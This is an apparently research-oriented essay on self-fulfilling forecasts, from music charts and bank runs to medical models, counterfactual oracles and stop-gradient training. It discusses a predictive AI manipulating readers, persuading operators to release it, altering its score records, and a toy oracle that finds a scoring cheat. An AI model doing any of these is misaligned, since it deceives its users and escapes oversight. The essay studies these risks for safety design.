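People use a popularity chart much as they would a forecast, as a sign of what others will choose. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, ran an online market in which 12,207 participants could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. In two separate copies of the market, they inverted the chart of 48 songs partway through, so that new participants saw the most popular song at the bottom with the download count of the least popular one, and so on through the list. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion was not self-fulfilling for the market as a whole.

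The best songs recovered after the swap. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, Van de Rijt (2019) reanalyzed the data, comparing the song that had led the chart with the one that had swapped places with it. Among the second half of the participants after the swap, the former leader had 75 downloads to the other song's 74 in one copy of the market and 99 to 58 in the other, although it had restarted from the bottom of the list.

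Van de Rijt's test is the slope test in another form. Suppose 90% of earlier choosers took the worse of two songs. If at least 90% of the next choosers also take it, its false lead will last, and if fewer do, the lead will shrink. The test compares f(p) with p, where p is now the popularity that people see. The inversion had put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs, and in all 20 the better song gained ground afterwards. So the false chart raised downloads of the weaker songs, as Salganik and Watts found, but not by enough to sustain their leads. The experiment ended while the gap was still closing, and van de Rijt accepts that some of the false leads might have stuck.

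The same may be true of songs of nearly equal quality. In *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran a market with 14,341 participants, some of whom saw the true download counts and others none. They found that stronger social influence made success more unequal and harder to predict, although the best songs rarely did poorly. Van de Rijt found that in 15 of the 16 separate copies of that market, the ranking moved closer to quality during the experiment. But the copies still differed at the end, and some pairs of songs of similar quality ranked in opposite orders in different copies.

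To follow the process to its end, van de Rijt ran a new experiment with 5,068 people and seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers or two candidates for office. Among people who saw no information about others' choices, between 31% and 41% picked the less-liked option, with an average of 37%. Most participants saw invented counts that gave this option a lead of about 93%, and about half of the first hundred of them picked it. The displayed popularity had risen by about 45 to 55 points and the choices by about 13, so each extra point of displayed popularity raised the option's share by 0.2 to 0.3 points (the slope). In all seven cases the false lead disappeared and the better-liked option won. Over the whole experiment, the invented counts raised the less-liked option's share by less than two points on average.

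In another condition, participants saw only options that two earlier participants had chosen, and the less-liked option won two of the seven contests. People couldn't choose an alternative they never saw. A platform that uses its own predictions to decide what to display, like the video site in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example, therefore influences the outcome more than a chart that people may ignore.

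Van de Rijt says that false leads generally fade, but names bank runs as an exception. A good song is still good when nobody downloads it, so each new listener can correct the crowd's mistake, whereas a sound bank fails once enough depositors withdraw. The music market therefore shows influence, and perhaps several stable rankings among closely matched songs, while the bank-run game shows why some forecasts don't fade.

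### Election forecasts

Many people see a candidate's chance of winning on websites before they decide whether to vote. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested how such forecasts affect voting in a game with 1,171 people. In each of five rounds, they randomly assigned players to one of two teams and showed them a made-up chance that their team would win. Players could then pay $1 to vote for their team. They gained $2 if it won and lost $2 if it lost. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the forecast was 20 points away from even odds, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points away. Projected vote shares had no detectable effect.

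The slope test concerns the chance of winning, not turnout. A 3.4-point fall in turnout for a 20-point change in the forecast is far below one-for-one, but in a close race a small change in turnout can greatly change the chance of winning. If both sides lose voters at the same rate, however, that chance stays the same, and Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that it mattered whether the forecast favoured the player's own team. The test therefore needs an extreme case in which only one side's supporters read the forecast.

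Suppose that the race is tied and that 60% of each side's supporters would normally vote. The forecast of one side's chance of winning then drops from 50% to 40%, and only that side reads it. At the rate found in the game, that side's turnout falls to 58.3% and its share of the vote to 49.3%. The effect on its chance of winning depends on how far the final vote usually strays from the polls. In the hypothetical Senate races that Westwood and colleagues used in another experiment, an expected vote share of 55% meant an 87% chance of winning, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. The side's chance of winning would then fall by about 6 points, less than the 10-point fall in the forecast. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it would fall by about 14 points, more than the forecast did.

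A forecast could therefore pass the slope test in a tightly polled race with a one-sided audience, but only if the audience's side is behind and real voters react as strongly as the players did. When the forecast puts that side ahead, its supporters also stay at home, which makes the forecast less likely to come true. Westwood and colleagues suspect this happened in the 2016 US presidential election, when the forecasting websites had mostly left-leaning audiences and gave Hillary Clinton at least a 70% chance of winning.

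Field experiments have produced conflicting results on whether polls affect turnout. Before the 2010 elections for US state governors, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed voters polls that indicated either a close race or a clear one. The polls changed voters' beliefs about the race but not their turnout. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect, though the researchers caution that their conclusion depends on assumptions about how far the polls had moved beliefs. In contrast, Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, found that such messages did raise turnout. Westwood and colleagues cite an earlier study with a much bigger effect, in which turnout fell 12 points in French overseas territories that voted after exit polls had come out. Those voters were reacting to a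 result that was already nearly known, which is very different from a forecast that creates its own result.

This evidence suggests that election forecasts have influence, but nobody has found a real election in which two different forecasts would each have been accurate. A forecaster with only one accurate number can still choose how to express it. In a survey of 4,151 people, Westwood and colleagues described the same race in two ways, telling some people that a candidate was expected to get 55% of the vote and others that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning. The first group expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, and the second expected 64.6%.

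A forecast can also affect other forecasts. On the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. The Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt moved above 50%, and yields on US government bonds briefly jumped. Anyone checking the faulty forecast against the betting market would have found that the two roughly agreed.

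### An investor whom others copy

In a 2026 essay, the legal scholar Saul Levmore uses Warren Buffett as an example of a forecaster the market trusts. Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, outperformed the stock market over many years. When Buffett buys shares in a company, other investors copy him and the price rises, so his prediction that the shares were worth buying comes true. If the company's later earnings disappoint, the price falls again.

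Levmore then argues that such predictions can also defeat themselves. Suppose Buffett announces that private equity is overvalued, and investors take their money elsewhere. Private equity firms, which invest mainly in companies that are not traded on stock exchanges, then have less to invest. They put it only into the best companies on their lists, so their rate of return goes up. Buffett's reputation suffers because his prediction of poor returns has led to better ones.

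In neither case can the investor choose between several accurate predictions. In the private equity case, a more optimistic forecast brings in more money, which goes to worse companies and lowers the return, so only one forecast can be accurate. In the case of the shares, a more optimistic forecast raises the price, but earnings eventually pull it back. Levmore offers this as theory and admits that it would be hard to test, because so many other things affect returns.

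Another of Levmore's examples is closer to a bank run. If the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, predicts a recession, even a factory owner who knows that such predictions can fulfil themselves has reason to postpone building, because other people will believe the forecast and spend less. A trusted forecaster might then be able to choose between a recession and steady growth, but Levmore doesn't estimate how strongly firms react.

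There is some evidence that people react to economic forecasts even when the forecasts have no basis. In *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* (Petropoulos Petalas, van Schie and Hendriks Vettehen, 2017), 40 people played 180 rounds of a game in which they could make money by inflating a balloon, at the risk of bursting it. Messages that the odds might improve or worsen changed how much risk the players took and how much they earned, although the odds stayed the same.

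### Medical models that stay accurate while patients do worse

Hospitals use prediction models to estimate outcomes such as a patient's chance of survival, and doctors may consider these estimates when choosing a treatment. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that using a model to guide treatment can harm a group of patients without any loss of discrimination, the model's ability to tell apart patients who will do well and patients who will do badly. The result is mathematical and does not show how many patients such models have harmed.

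In an invented case, a hospital gives every patient the same burdensome treatment, and 40 in 100 patients with an aggressive tumour survive, compared with 70 in 100 with a mild tumour. A model learns these rates, and doctors stop treating patients whose predicted survival is below 50%, to spare them the burden. Without the treatment, only 20 in 100 patients with an aggressive tumour survive.

A common measure of discrimination is how often, in pairs of one survivor and one patient who died, the model gave the survivor the better outlook, with ties counting as half. This figure rose from 65% before doctors used the model to 75% afterwards, even though twenty more people died.

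A calibration check, which tests whether 40% of patients with a predicted survival of 40% actually survive, would reveal that something had changed. But if engineers then retrain the model on the new records, it will predict 20% survival for patients with aggressive tumours, and that prediction will be exactly right. Doctors will keep withholding the treatment, so the new records will include no treated patients with aggressive tumours to show that the treatment worked.

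Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because it has changed nothing. For example, suppose that doctors in the invented hospital withhold the treatment only when predicted survival is below 30%. Predictions of 40% and 20% for aggressive tumours would then both be self-fulfilling, because the first leads to treatment and 40% survival, while the second leads to no treatment and 20% survival.

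A model trained where doctors had always treated patients with an aggressive tumour would predict 40% survival for them, and one trained where doctors never had would predict 20%. Each would be calibrated before and after deployment and would not change treatment at its own hospital. Past practice would therefore determine which of the two accurate predictions each hospital's model made. If the first hospital adopted the second hospital's model, it would stop treating these patients and 20 more in every 100 would die, yet the model's predictions would be correct.

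### When an AI forecaster would have a choice

In the invented hospital, a prediction of either 20% or 40% survival would prove accurate, because the doctor's rule makes survival jump from 20% to 40% as the prediction passes 30%. This happens although the patients and doctors don't watch one another. A single reader is enough if that reader controls something that matters to the outcome and changes course at a threshold. An AI forecaster that advises one lender about one borrower, or one ministry about one programme, could therefore face the same choice as the newspaper without having a wide audience.

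For a forecast to steer an outcome that depends on many people, they have to hear the same forecast and know that others have heard it. Drawing on an earlier experiment by Duffy and Fisher, Arifovic and Jiang say a message can coordinate a group only if its meaning is clear, everyone can see it, and people have had some experience in which it matched what happened. A newspaper forecast easily meets the visibility requirement, but an AI system that answers each depositor privately does not, unless depositors know that most of the others are asking the same system.

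An AI forecaster would differ most from the random messages on the third requirement. Two of the groups in the 2014 experiment stopped following the messages after forecasts of few withdrawals had failed to come true. The computer had sent those forecasts without information about whether the players were ready to return to waiting. A predictor that could work out how players would react to each forecast would predict few withdrawals only when enough of them would then wait, so its forecasts would stay accurate. In some rounds only a forecast of many withdrawals would have been accurate, and the predictor would have had no choice. But in rounds where either forecast would have come true, its record would have given the players a better reason to follow it than the random messages did.

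## The counterfactual oracle, which is scored only when nobody reads its answer

A predictor gains from choosing among accurate answers only if its score depends on what readers do. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a counterfactual oracle that avoids this by earning points only when nobody reads its answer. It writes each answer before anyone knows whether it will be read, so it has a reason to answer well every time and no reason to influence its readers.

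The counterfactual oracle is designed for a worst case in which the system may be far more intelligent than its users and at least one of its possible answers would persuade them to set it free. Operators could make such a system safe by switching it off after every answer, before anyone read the answer, but then it would have no reason to answer well. Scoring it on the answers that nobody reads gives it that reason.

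### Scoring only the hidden answers

The newspaper's question about the bank would go through these steps:

1. The newspaper asks for the chance of a run, and the oracle writes an answer.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer, say one time in ten. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure event.
3. If the device doesn't hide the answer, the oracle gets a score of zero and the operators shut it down. Only then does the newspaper print the answer.
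4. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever sees it. An automatic system records it, waits to see whether the run happens, and scores the oracle with a strictly proper rule.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the same procedure with a coin toss that selects either a "read mode" or a "reward mode". The reward is

R = I × S(o, F),

where o is the answer, F is what happens, S is the score, and I is 1 if the device hid the answer and 0 if it didn't. If the device hides answers with probability h, the average reward is h times the average score in the hidden cases.

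The answer can't change h, because the device works at random, and it can't change F in the hidden cases, because nobody has read it. The oracle therefore can't influence the outcomes it is scored on, so a strictly proper rule gives it the highest average score for reporting its true belief. That belief is the probability of a run given that nobody reads the answer, which is the baseline.

Suppose the baseline is 0.3 and the device hides one answer in ten. Under the quadratic rule, an answer of 0.3 averages 0.58 in the hidden cases, or 0.058 overall. An answer of 1, which was best for a forecaster scored on printed forecasts, now averages −0.40 in the hidden cases, or −0.040 overall. Printing that answer would still cause a run and make the forecast nearly right, but the oracle would get no credit because printed answers aren't scored.

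*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The score depends only on the copy without readers, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the copy with readers.

This works only if the oracle's zero score for answers that people read can't be changed. Suppose a manipulative answer would score nothing when hidden, but would have a 1% chance of getting the oracle a full point when printed, perhaps by persuading someone to alter its records. If the device hides one answer in ten, the manipulative answer averages 0.009 and the honest one 0.058. If it hides one in a thousand, the manipulative answer averages about 0.010 and the honest one 0.0006. Hiding fewer answers makes the oracle more useful, but it also means that a smaller chance of changing the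 score is enough to favor manipulation. The oracle must also aim to maximize only its reward for the present question, because an answer that people read today could affect how they treat the oracle tomorrow.

The automatic system must also be able to score a hidden answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer well only if doctors test the treatment even when they don't see the answer. *Contest*, Armstrong's call for good questions to put to an oracle, applies the same idea to research funding. Funders commit to choosing two teams at random whenever the answer stays hidden, funding both for a year, and comparing the results. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently outperform the others.

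Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the companies made profits of 0 to 25. When people did see it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden, but not when people saw them. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, it predicted 6, and the company made 7.8 when people saw the prediction.

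A prediction of 10.5 would have been exactly right for that company, and it was the only self-fulfilling one, because profit rose by only 0.6 for each extra point predicted. So for these companies, the design made every published prediction about 23% too low without removing any steering power. The experiment shows that the training works, but not that it is worth the loss of accuracy.

### Four predictors in a toy world

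Armstrong later compared four designs in a toy world where the choice matters more. In each round, a predictor announces a number x between −5 and 5. The outcome that follows depends partly on chance, and its average is

- 2x + 2 if x is below −1,
- x + 1 if x is between −1 and 1,
- −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 if x is above 1.

The average outcome equals the announcement at −2 and at 4. The number of such fixed points is usually odd, but it can be even here because outcomes can fall outside the range of allowed predictions. The fixed point at −2 is repelling because the slope there is 2, and the one at 4 is attracting because the slope there is about −0.83.

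The predictor's loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, so random variation in the outcome adds to the loss even when the prediction is right on average. The outcome's standard deviation is 0 for predictions of −2.5 or less, 1 for predictions between −2.5 and 1, and equal to the prediction above 1. The average loss is therefore 1 at −2 and 16 at 4. At −2.5, where the outcome is always −3, the loss is only 0.25, although the prediction is wrong. Armstrong also added a tiny region around 2.5 where the loss is zero, to represent an answer that hacks the scoring or tricks the humans.

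| Design | Prediction it settled on | Average outcome once published | Average loss once published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deluded, 69.3% of runs | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Deluded, 30.7% of runs | −5 | −8 | 9 |
| Low-bandwidth, 50.3% of runs | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Low-bandwidth, 49.7% of runs | −3 | −4 | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | 2.5 | 2.5, by cheating | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The "deluded" oracle ignores its own influence. It starts with a random prediction, then announces the average of all the outcomes so far. Over 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each, it ended at either 4 or −5, the lowest number allowed. It never settled at −2, the accurate answer with the smaller loss, because predictions near −2 move away from it. Starting points above −2 make up 70% of the range, and 69.3% of the runs ended at 4, so the random start largely determined the outcome.

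The low-bandwidth oracle can announce only the eleven whole numbers. It spends 1,000 rounds trying each in turn, then sticks with the one that had the lowest average loss. About half the time it chose −2, which is accurate because the average outcome after that prediction is also −2. Otherwise it chose −3, which is a full point too high because the average outcome is then −4. The two predictions have the same expected loss because the error at −3 adds as much loss as the random variation at −2. Luck in the trial rounds therefore determined which one the oracle chose, and so whether the average outcome was −2 or −4.

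The high-bandwidth oracle uses the same method with 101 possible predictions, a tenth of a point apart. It found the cheat at 2.5 and announced only 2.5 from then on.

In the counterfactual version, each round has a one-in-ten chance of an erasure, in which the world sees a 0 instead of the prediction. The oracle averages past outcomes as the deluded one does, but it uses only the rounds with an erasure. The average outcome after a 0 is 1, so its prediction quickly approached 1. The cheat of predicting 2.5 doesn't help it, because the world never sees a 2.5 in those rounds. Its published predictions are wrong, since announcing 1 leads to an average outcome of 2. But its loss of 2 is still far below the loss of 16 for the accurate answer of 4, which produces very unpredictable outcomes.

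### A short list of permitted answers

The low-bandwidth oracle comes from the same paper as the counterfactual one. People always read its answer, but it can choose only from a list that its designers have checked in advance to leave out anything that might persuade someone to release the oracle. In the extreme case, it can answer only yes or no. For longer answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the shortest message that could do harm and permitting only shorter ones.

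A list of ten answers allows at most ten different outcomes to one question, but it doesn't limit how far apart they are. If the newspaper's system can answer only 10% or 90%, its choice can still change the chance of a run by 80 percentage points. An editor could remove the 90% answer, but then the editor would be making the choice instead of the system.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend restricting the questions as well. The safest questions are those whose outcome doesn't depend on anyone hearing the answer. Failing that, a question should be "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether the oracle is scored in a world where people hear its answer or in one where nobody does. The bank question fails this test. If the baseline is 0.3 and the list is 10%, 60% and 90%, 10% is the only best answer when the newspaper prints nothing, but 90% scores as well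 as 10% when it prints the answer.

Asking which share on an exchange will do best next week may also fail, because investors may buy whichever share the oracle names. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it.

Several short answers can add up to a long one, as a series of rounded probabilities can. Suppose designers consider messages of up to five bits safe but want the answer to a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. If they ask a separate oracle for each half, the two halves could form a harmful message that neither contains alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow splitting the answer this way only if someone can check the first half and score the first oracle before asking the second.

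### The reader is not in the world that the answer describes

Heitzig objects that the counterfactual oracle answers the wrong question. People who ask an oracle intend to read its answer, and once they do, the assumption that nobody reads it is false. In Heitzig's numerical version of the start-up, the founder's chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle says nothing. A counterfactual oracle would announce 0.4, and the chance would then fall to about 0.31.

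The counterfactual oracle's answer can still be useful if readers know what it means. Armstrong (2019) argues in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it is easier to interpret than a self-fulfilling prediction. It is an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had seen the prediction. A self-fulfilling prediction could be anywhere on the scale, and readers can't tell where without understanding the world very well.

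How much the objection matters depends on the question. If the baseline is b, the oracle announces b and the true probability becomes f(b), so the published answer is wrong by the difference. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p and a baseline of 0.3, it is wrong by 5 points. On the bank question, the same baseline gives an error of 5.4 points, and no baseline would give an error above 8.1. Losing a few points of accuracy is a good exchange for a predictor that can no longer move the chance of a run by 80 points, though the newspaper also gives up the chance to calm depositors by printing 10%.

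The design therefore requires only that readers react little to the answer the oracle actually gives. Forecasts of the weather or of a distant election easily meet this condition, as do most forecasts that one person reads privately about events they can't control. The design can work for a question even when a cleverly chosen false answer would have a huge effect, because influencing readers doesn't improve the oracle's score.

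The published answer is furthest from the truth when readers act to prevent what it predicts. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, and distancing keeps cases low. No forecast probability is accurate, because a high one prevents the cases and a low one allows them. Without a forecast there would be no distancing and many cases, so a counterfactual oracle would announce 100%. Policymakers would then impose distancing, and cases would stay low.

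That answer is completely wrong as a forecast, but it is the warning policymakers needed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes more generally that people who ask an oracle to identify future dangers want its predictions to be self-negating.

Boeken and colleagues solve the example differently. They ask for two forecasts, one for what happens without distancing (many cases) and one for what happens with it (few cases). Both stay correct whatever policymakers decide, because the forecasts affect the number of cases only through that decision. A newspaper can't use this method for a bank run, because the depositors' response to the forecast is the run itself.

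The design also doesn't prevent readers from responding badly to an honest answer. In the invented hospital, where doctors withhold treatment if predicted survival is below 50%, a counterfactual model would predict 40% for patients with aggressive tumours. Doctors who read that prediction would leave these patients untreated, and only 20 in 100 would survive.

But engineers could see the harm by looking at the hidden cases, whereas retraining an ordinary model conceals it. Doctors would still treat the patients whose predictions they didn't see, so the model would keep predicting 40% survival however often engineers retrained it, while survival among the other patients was 20%. Armstrong suggests a similar comparison as a general check, in which an oracle makes one forecast assuming its answer stays hidden and another without that assumption. The gap between the two shows how far a prediction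 could manipulate events.

### Several oracles at once

The argument for the design assumes that nobody receives a forecast in the hidden cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users not to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle could anticipate this, its best answer would be a forecast of what happens after people read the second oracle's answer. But users can't stop other people from running their own oracles.

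Suppose two newspapers each run a counterfactual oracle. Depositors who see only one forecast react as in the bank example, and the chance of a run is 0.3 if they see none. Each newspaper hides its answer one time in a hundred, independently of the other. Whenever the first newspaper hides its forecast, 99% of the time depositors are reading the second one's, so the first oracle learns to predict the reaction to its rival. The same is true in reverse. Two identical oracles will settle on a forecast p for which

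p = 0.99 f(p) + 0.01 × 0.3.

This equation has three solutions, at about 0.10, 0.61 and 0.88, nearly the same as the three self-fulfilling forecasts. The solutions at 0.10 and 0.88 are attracting, so the early forecasts determine which of the two the oracles approach. Neither oracle gains by influencing its own readers, but the pair can still drift towards a forecast that makes a run likely, and neither settles on the baseline of 0.3.

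Hiding answers more often helps. If each newspaper hides one in ten answers, there is only one solution, but it is about 0.13, still far from 0.3. The newspapers could solve the problem entirely by using the same random draw, so that both answers were always hidden together, but every other oracle that depositors consult would have to use that draw too.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is more pessimistic about the general case. It considers AI models that predict what would be observed under a stated assumption, such as that nobody sees their output. Because one model may try to predict another, which may in turn be predicting the first, the paper finds no clean way to make a model ignore every situation of this kind. It proposes that models predict only worlds that contain no powerful AI systems.

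### Messages written by other AI systems

A counterfactual oracle can also be dangerous when its answer is a long text instead of a number. Suppose researchers ask it to predict the full text of the coming year's most influential scientific paper, as it would appear if nobody read the oracle's answer. If an AI system with harmful aims would write that paper, the most accurate prediction is a copy of it. The researchers would then be reading a text by a system that might want to manipulate them, even though the oracle would not.

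It isn't obvious why such a system would try to influence those readers. It exists in the world where the oracle's answer stayed hidden, so it gains nothing there from influencing a world where people read the answer. It would have to care about that other world, or follow a theory of rational choice under which it should act as if it did. *Conditioning Predictive Models* mentions one family of theories that might have this implication, acausal decision theory, among the things that could still give a predictor an incentive to manipulate the world even when it predicts a world without its answer.

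The message could also come from a later time than the question asks about. If people in the world where the answer goes unread consult another oracle, its answer may contain a text from a later year, which the first oracle would copy. Users could prevent this by not consulting any oracle after an erasure until the period covered by the question had passed. They would lose little by waiting if erasures were rare, and they could insure against the loss. But the rule would protect them only if they and everyone else with an oracle followed it.

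The danger grows with the length of the answer. It is small when the oracle gives only the probability of a bank run, and greatest for the long answers that make a highly capable oracle most valuable, such as proofs or designs.

Restricting the oracle to worlds without powerful AI would keep out harmful authors, but it would strengthen Heitzig's objection. People who consult a powerful AI system live in a world that contains at least one, so an answer about a world with none may not be a useful guide to theirs, even if it is safe to read.

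### Choosing the unread world

The counterfactual oracle doesn't choose among self-fulfilling answers, but its designers still have to choose a placeholder for people to see when the answer is hidden. In Armstrong's toy world, the placeholder is 0. If it were 2, the average outcome in the hidden rounds would be about 3.7, so the oracle would announce 3.7, and the average outcome would then be about 4.2. If it were −3, the oracle would announce −4, and the average outcome would be −6. The designers can therefore steer the outcome over a wide range by changing the placeholder.

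When the oracle's answer is withheld, a newspaper would leave a blank space instead of printing a misleading number. But if it usually prints a forecast, a blank may frighten depositors, who might suspect that the forecast was too alarming to publish. The baseline probability would then be higher than if the paper had never published forecasts. A note saying that a lottery had removed the forecast might lead to a third probability. Nobody reads the answer in any of these cases, and the oracle will report the probability for whichever one the newspaper creates.

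This power is much smaller than the power to choose between 10% and 90%, as long as depositors treat all these blanks alike. It is also easier to see, because the newspaper has to choose the blank openly before it asks anything. But a publisher who wanted a particular forecast could still get closer to it by choosing a suitable blank.

### Asking about an unread world without hiding anything

Users get nothing when the answer is hidden, and the oracle learns only from those cases, perhaps after waiting months for each outcome. Several later proposals still ask the oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer, but they don't hide any answers.

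Armstrong's 2019 version works without rewards. It predicts the next observation in a sequence, and its records include a special message whenever operators have erased one of its predictions. It makes each new prediction as if this message had just appeared. It still needs some real erasures to learn from.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* removes the erasures. Its oracle plans its answers inside a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen, although in reality they always see the answer. Because the oracle's records contain no blank screens, it must estimate the effect of one from other evidence. The paper suggests using occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. A weather forecast, for example, tells depositors nothing about the bank.

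In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts the world but has no goals in it. Its users could ask how likely an event is if the system's output has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. This builds the condition into the question. The condition need not be true, but it must be consistent with what the system has learned. If the training data rule it out completely, its probability is zero, and any probability conditional on it is undefined. Any answer could then appear valid, and the system would again be choosing which one to give.

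They also propose running a second copy of the system to estimate whether showing people the answer would cause harm. The second copy can't change the answer. This would help in the hospital example, where the honest prediction does harm. Someone would still have to decide how much predicted harm is enough to withhold the answer.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is part of the same programme but proposes a different question, which is how likely an event would be if the system were to output q, for several values of q. The answers are values of the reaction function f, so Heitzig's objection about the wrong world doesn't apply to them, although Heitzig groups the paper with proposals that ask about a deleted answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later paper from the same programme, also has the system forecast the effects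 of the answers it releases.

Fornasiere and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to ensure that a system evaluates such questions accurately. Only one output is published each time, so we can check only one of the answers against what happens. Even if every answer were correct, the newspaper would still have to choose which of its three self-fulfilling forecasts to publish.

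## Predictors trained to ignore the effect of their own answers

A counterfactual oracle learns only from answers that nobody reads. Another approach lets people read every answer and scores the predictor on what happens next, but gives it no credit for having changed the event. Such a predictor settles on an accurate answer. If a question has several, AI safety researchers disagree about whether settling on one of them counts as steering.

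### Taking the outcome as given

After each answer, training software usually makes a small change to the model that would have raised its score. If people have read the answer, a different forecast could have scored better by being closer to the true chance of the event or by changing that chance. A *stop-gradient*, named after a software command that treats a quantity as a constant, keeps the training from exploiting the effect on the event. It holds the true chance, f(p), constant while the software works out how to change the forecast, p.

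Under the quadratic rule, a training step with a stop-gradient moves the forecast in proportion to

f(p) − p.

Without the stop-gradient, the step is proportional to

f(p) − p + (p − 0.5) × f′(p),

where f′(p) is the slope of f. The extra term pushes the forecast away from 0.5 wherever readers follow it, because events close to certainty are easier to predict.

Suppose the newspaper forecasts a 0.55 chance of a bank run. The true chance is then 0.538, so f(p) − p is −0.012. With a stop-gradient, training lowers the forecast until it reaches the accurate answer of 0.1. Without one, the extra term adds 0.062, so training raises the forecast to 1, the score-maximising prediction.

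The step f(p) − p is zero only at a self-fulfilling prediction. Treutlein and Hudson, two of the researchers behind the bank-run example, prove a similar result for strictly proper scoring rules. An answer p, like a model, is performatively stable if no other answer would have scored better on the outcomes that p brings about. When the answer is p, the event has probability f(p), and a strictly proper rule gives the best average score only to the answer f(p). A stable answer p must therefore equal f(p), so it is a fixed point.

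They also describe the contrast with a score-maximiser as a game. One player picks the announcement that best fits the current belief, and the other picks the belief that best fits the announcement. If they choose at the same time, the only outcomes that neither player wants to change are fixed points. If the announcer goes first and anticipates the other's response, the result is the score-maximising prediction.

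A stop-gradient also removes some of the designer's influence. The bonus for runs would lead an honest score-maximiser to choose 0.9, but here it never changes a training step, because it is the same for every forecast when the outcome is held fixed.

Ordinary training on recorded outcomes ignores the effect of the predictor's answers without any special command, because the software has a record of whether the run happened but no formula for how readers responded. Changing the training method can remove this property, even if the scoring rule stays the same. For example, the system might try many forecasts, record the average score of each after publication, and choose the best. Armstrong's high-bandwidth oracle did this and found the cheat at 2.5. Reinforcement learning methods that strengthen whichever answers scored well also lead to the score-maximising prediction.

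### The starting point decides between 0.1 and 0.9

Suppose the newspaper covers a long series of similar banks, and each time prints the rate of runs that followed its previous forecast, as a predictor fully retrained on the latest data would. The table shows its forecasts when the first one is 0.5 or 0.7.

| Round | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.718 |
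| 3 | 0.410 | 0.759 |
| 6 | 0.263 | 0.824 |
| 9 | 0.135 | 0.870 |
| 12 | 0.103 | 0.891 |

The forecasts approach 0.1 in one case and 0.9 in the other. The procedure never compares those two answers. It only corrects its last error, so the starting forecast and the readers' reactions determine which answer it approaches. Forecasts that start at 0.59 and 0.61 also end up 80 percentage points apart, though they take longer. From 0.59, the forecast takes eleven rounds to fall to 0.5 and then follows the first column of the table.

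A system that can predict its readers' reactions well enough could simulate these rounds without real banks before publishing anything, and readers would see only the last number.

Smaller training steps lead to the same two answers for the bank, but they change the result on some other questions. On the bypass, where f(p) = 1 − 1.5p, full re-forecasting never reached the accurate forecast of 0.4. If the forecaster instead moves only a fifth of the way towards the observed rate each time, it goes from 0.5 to 0.45, then 0.425, and gradually approaches 0.4. Treutlein and Hudson prove that small enough steps converge to any fixed point where the slope of f is below 1, even if it is steeply negative, as long as they start close enough. The slope at the bank's fixed point of 0.6 is 1.225, so small steps move away from it too.

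The starting value therefore matters a great deal to depositors. A model trained on records from before the newspaper printed any forecasts would start near the baseline. A baseline of 0.3 would lead to 0.1, and one of 0.65 would lead to 0.9. Engineers with no records might start at 0.5 because it seems neutral. That leads to 0.1 here because the repelling point is at 0.6. If the repelling point were at 0.4, the same start would lead to 0.9.

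Chance can also decide which self-fulfilling prediction a forecaster settles on. A real forecaster sees whether each bank had a run, but not the true probability of one. Suppose its forecast is 0.6 and moves a tenth of the way towards each outcome. A run at the first bank raises the forecast to 0.64, and a month without one lowers it to 0.54. The first outcome therefore pushes the forecasts for all the later banks in one direction, although later luck may reverse this. Anyone who wanted runs could also cause them by raising an early forecast above 0.6, and every later forecast would then look like an honest correction.

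### When a single stable answer is hard to find

For a yes-or-no question with a continuous reaction function, a forecaster who knows f can always find a fixed point by halving the range. The true chance at 0.5 is 0.476, which is below the forecast, so there must be a fixed point lower down. The true chance at 0.25 is 0.199, so there must be one lower still. A few more halvings arrive at 0.1. (The method would never find 0.9, because its first test discards the upper half.)

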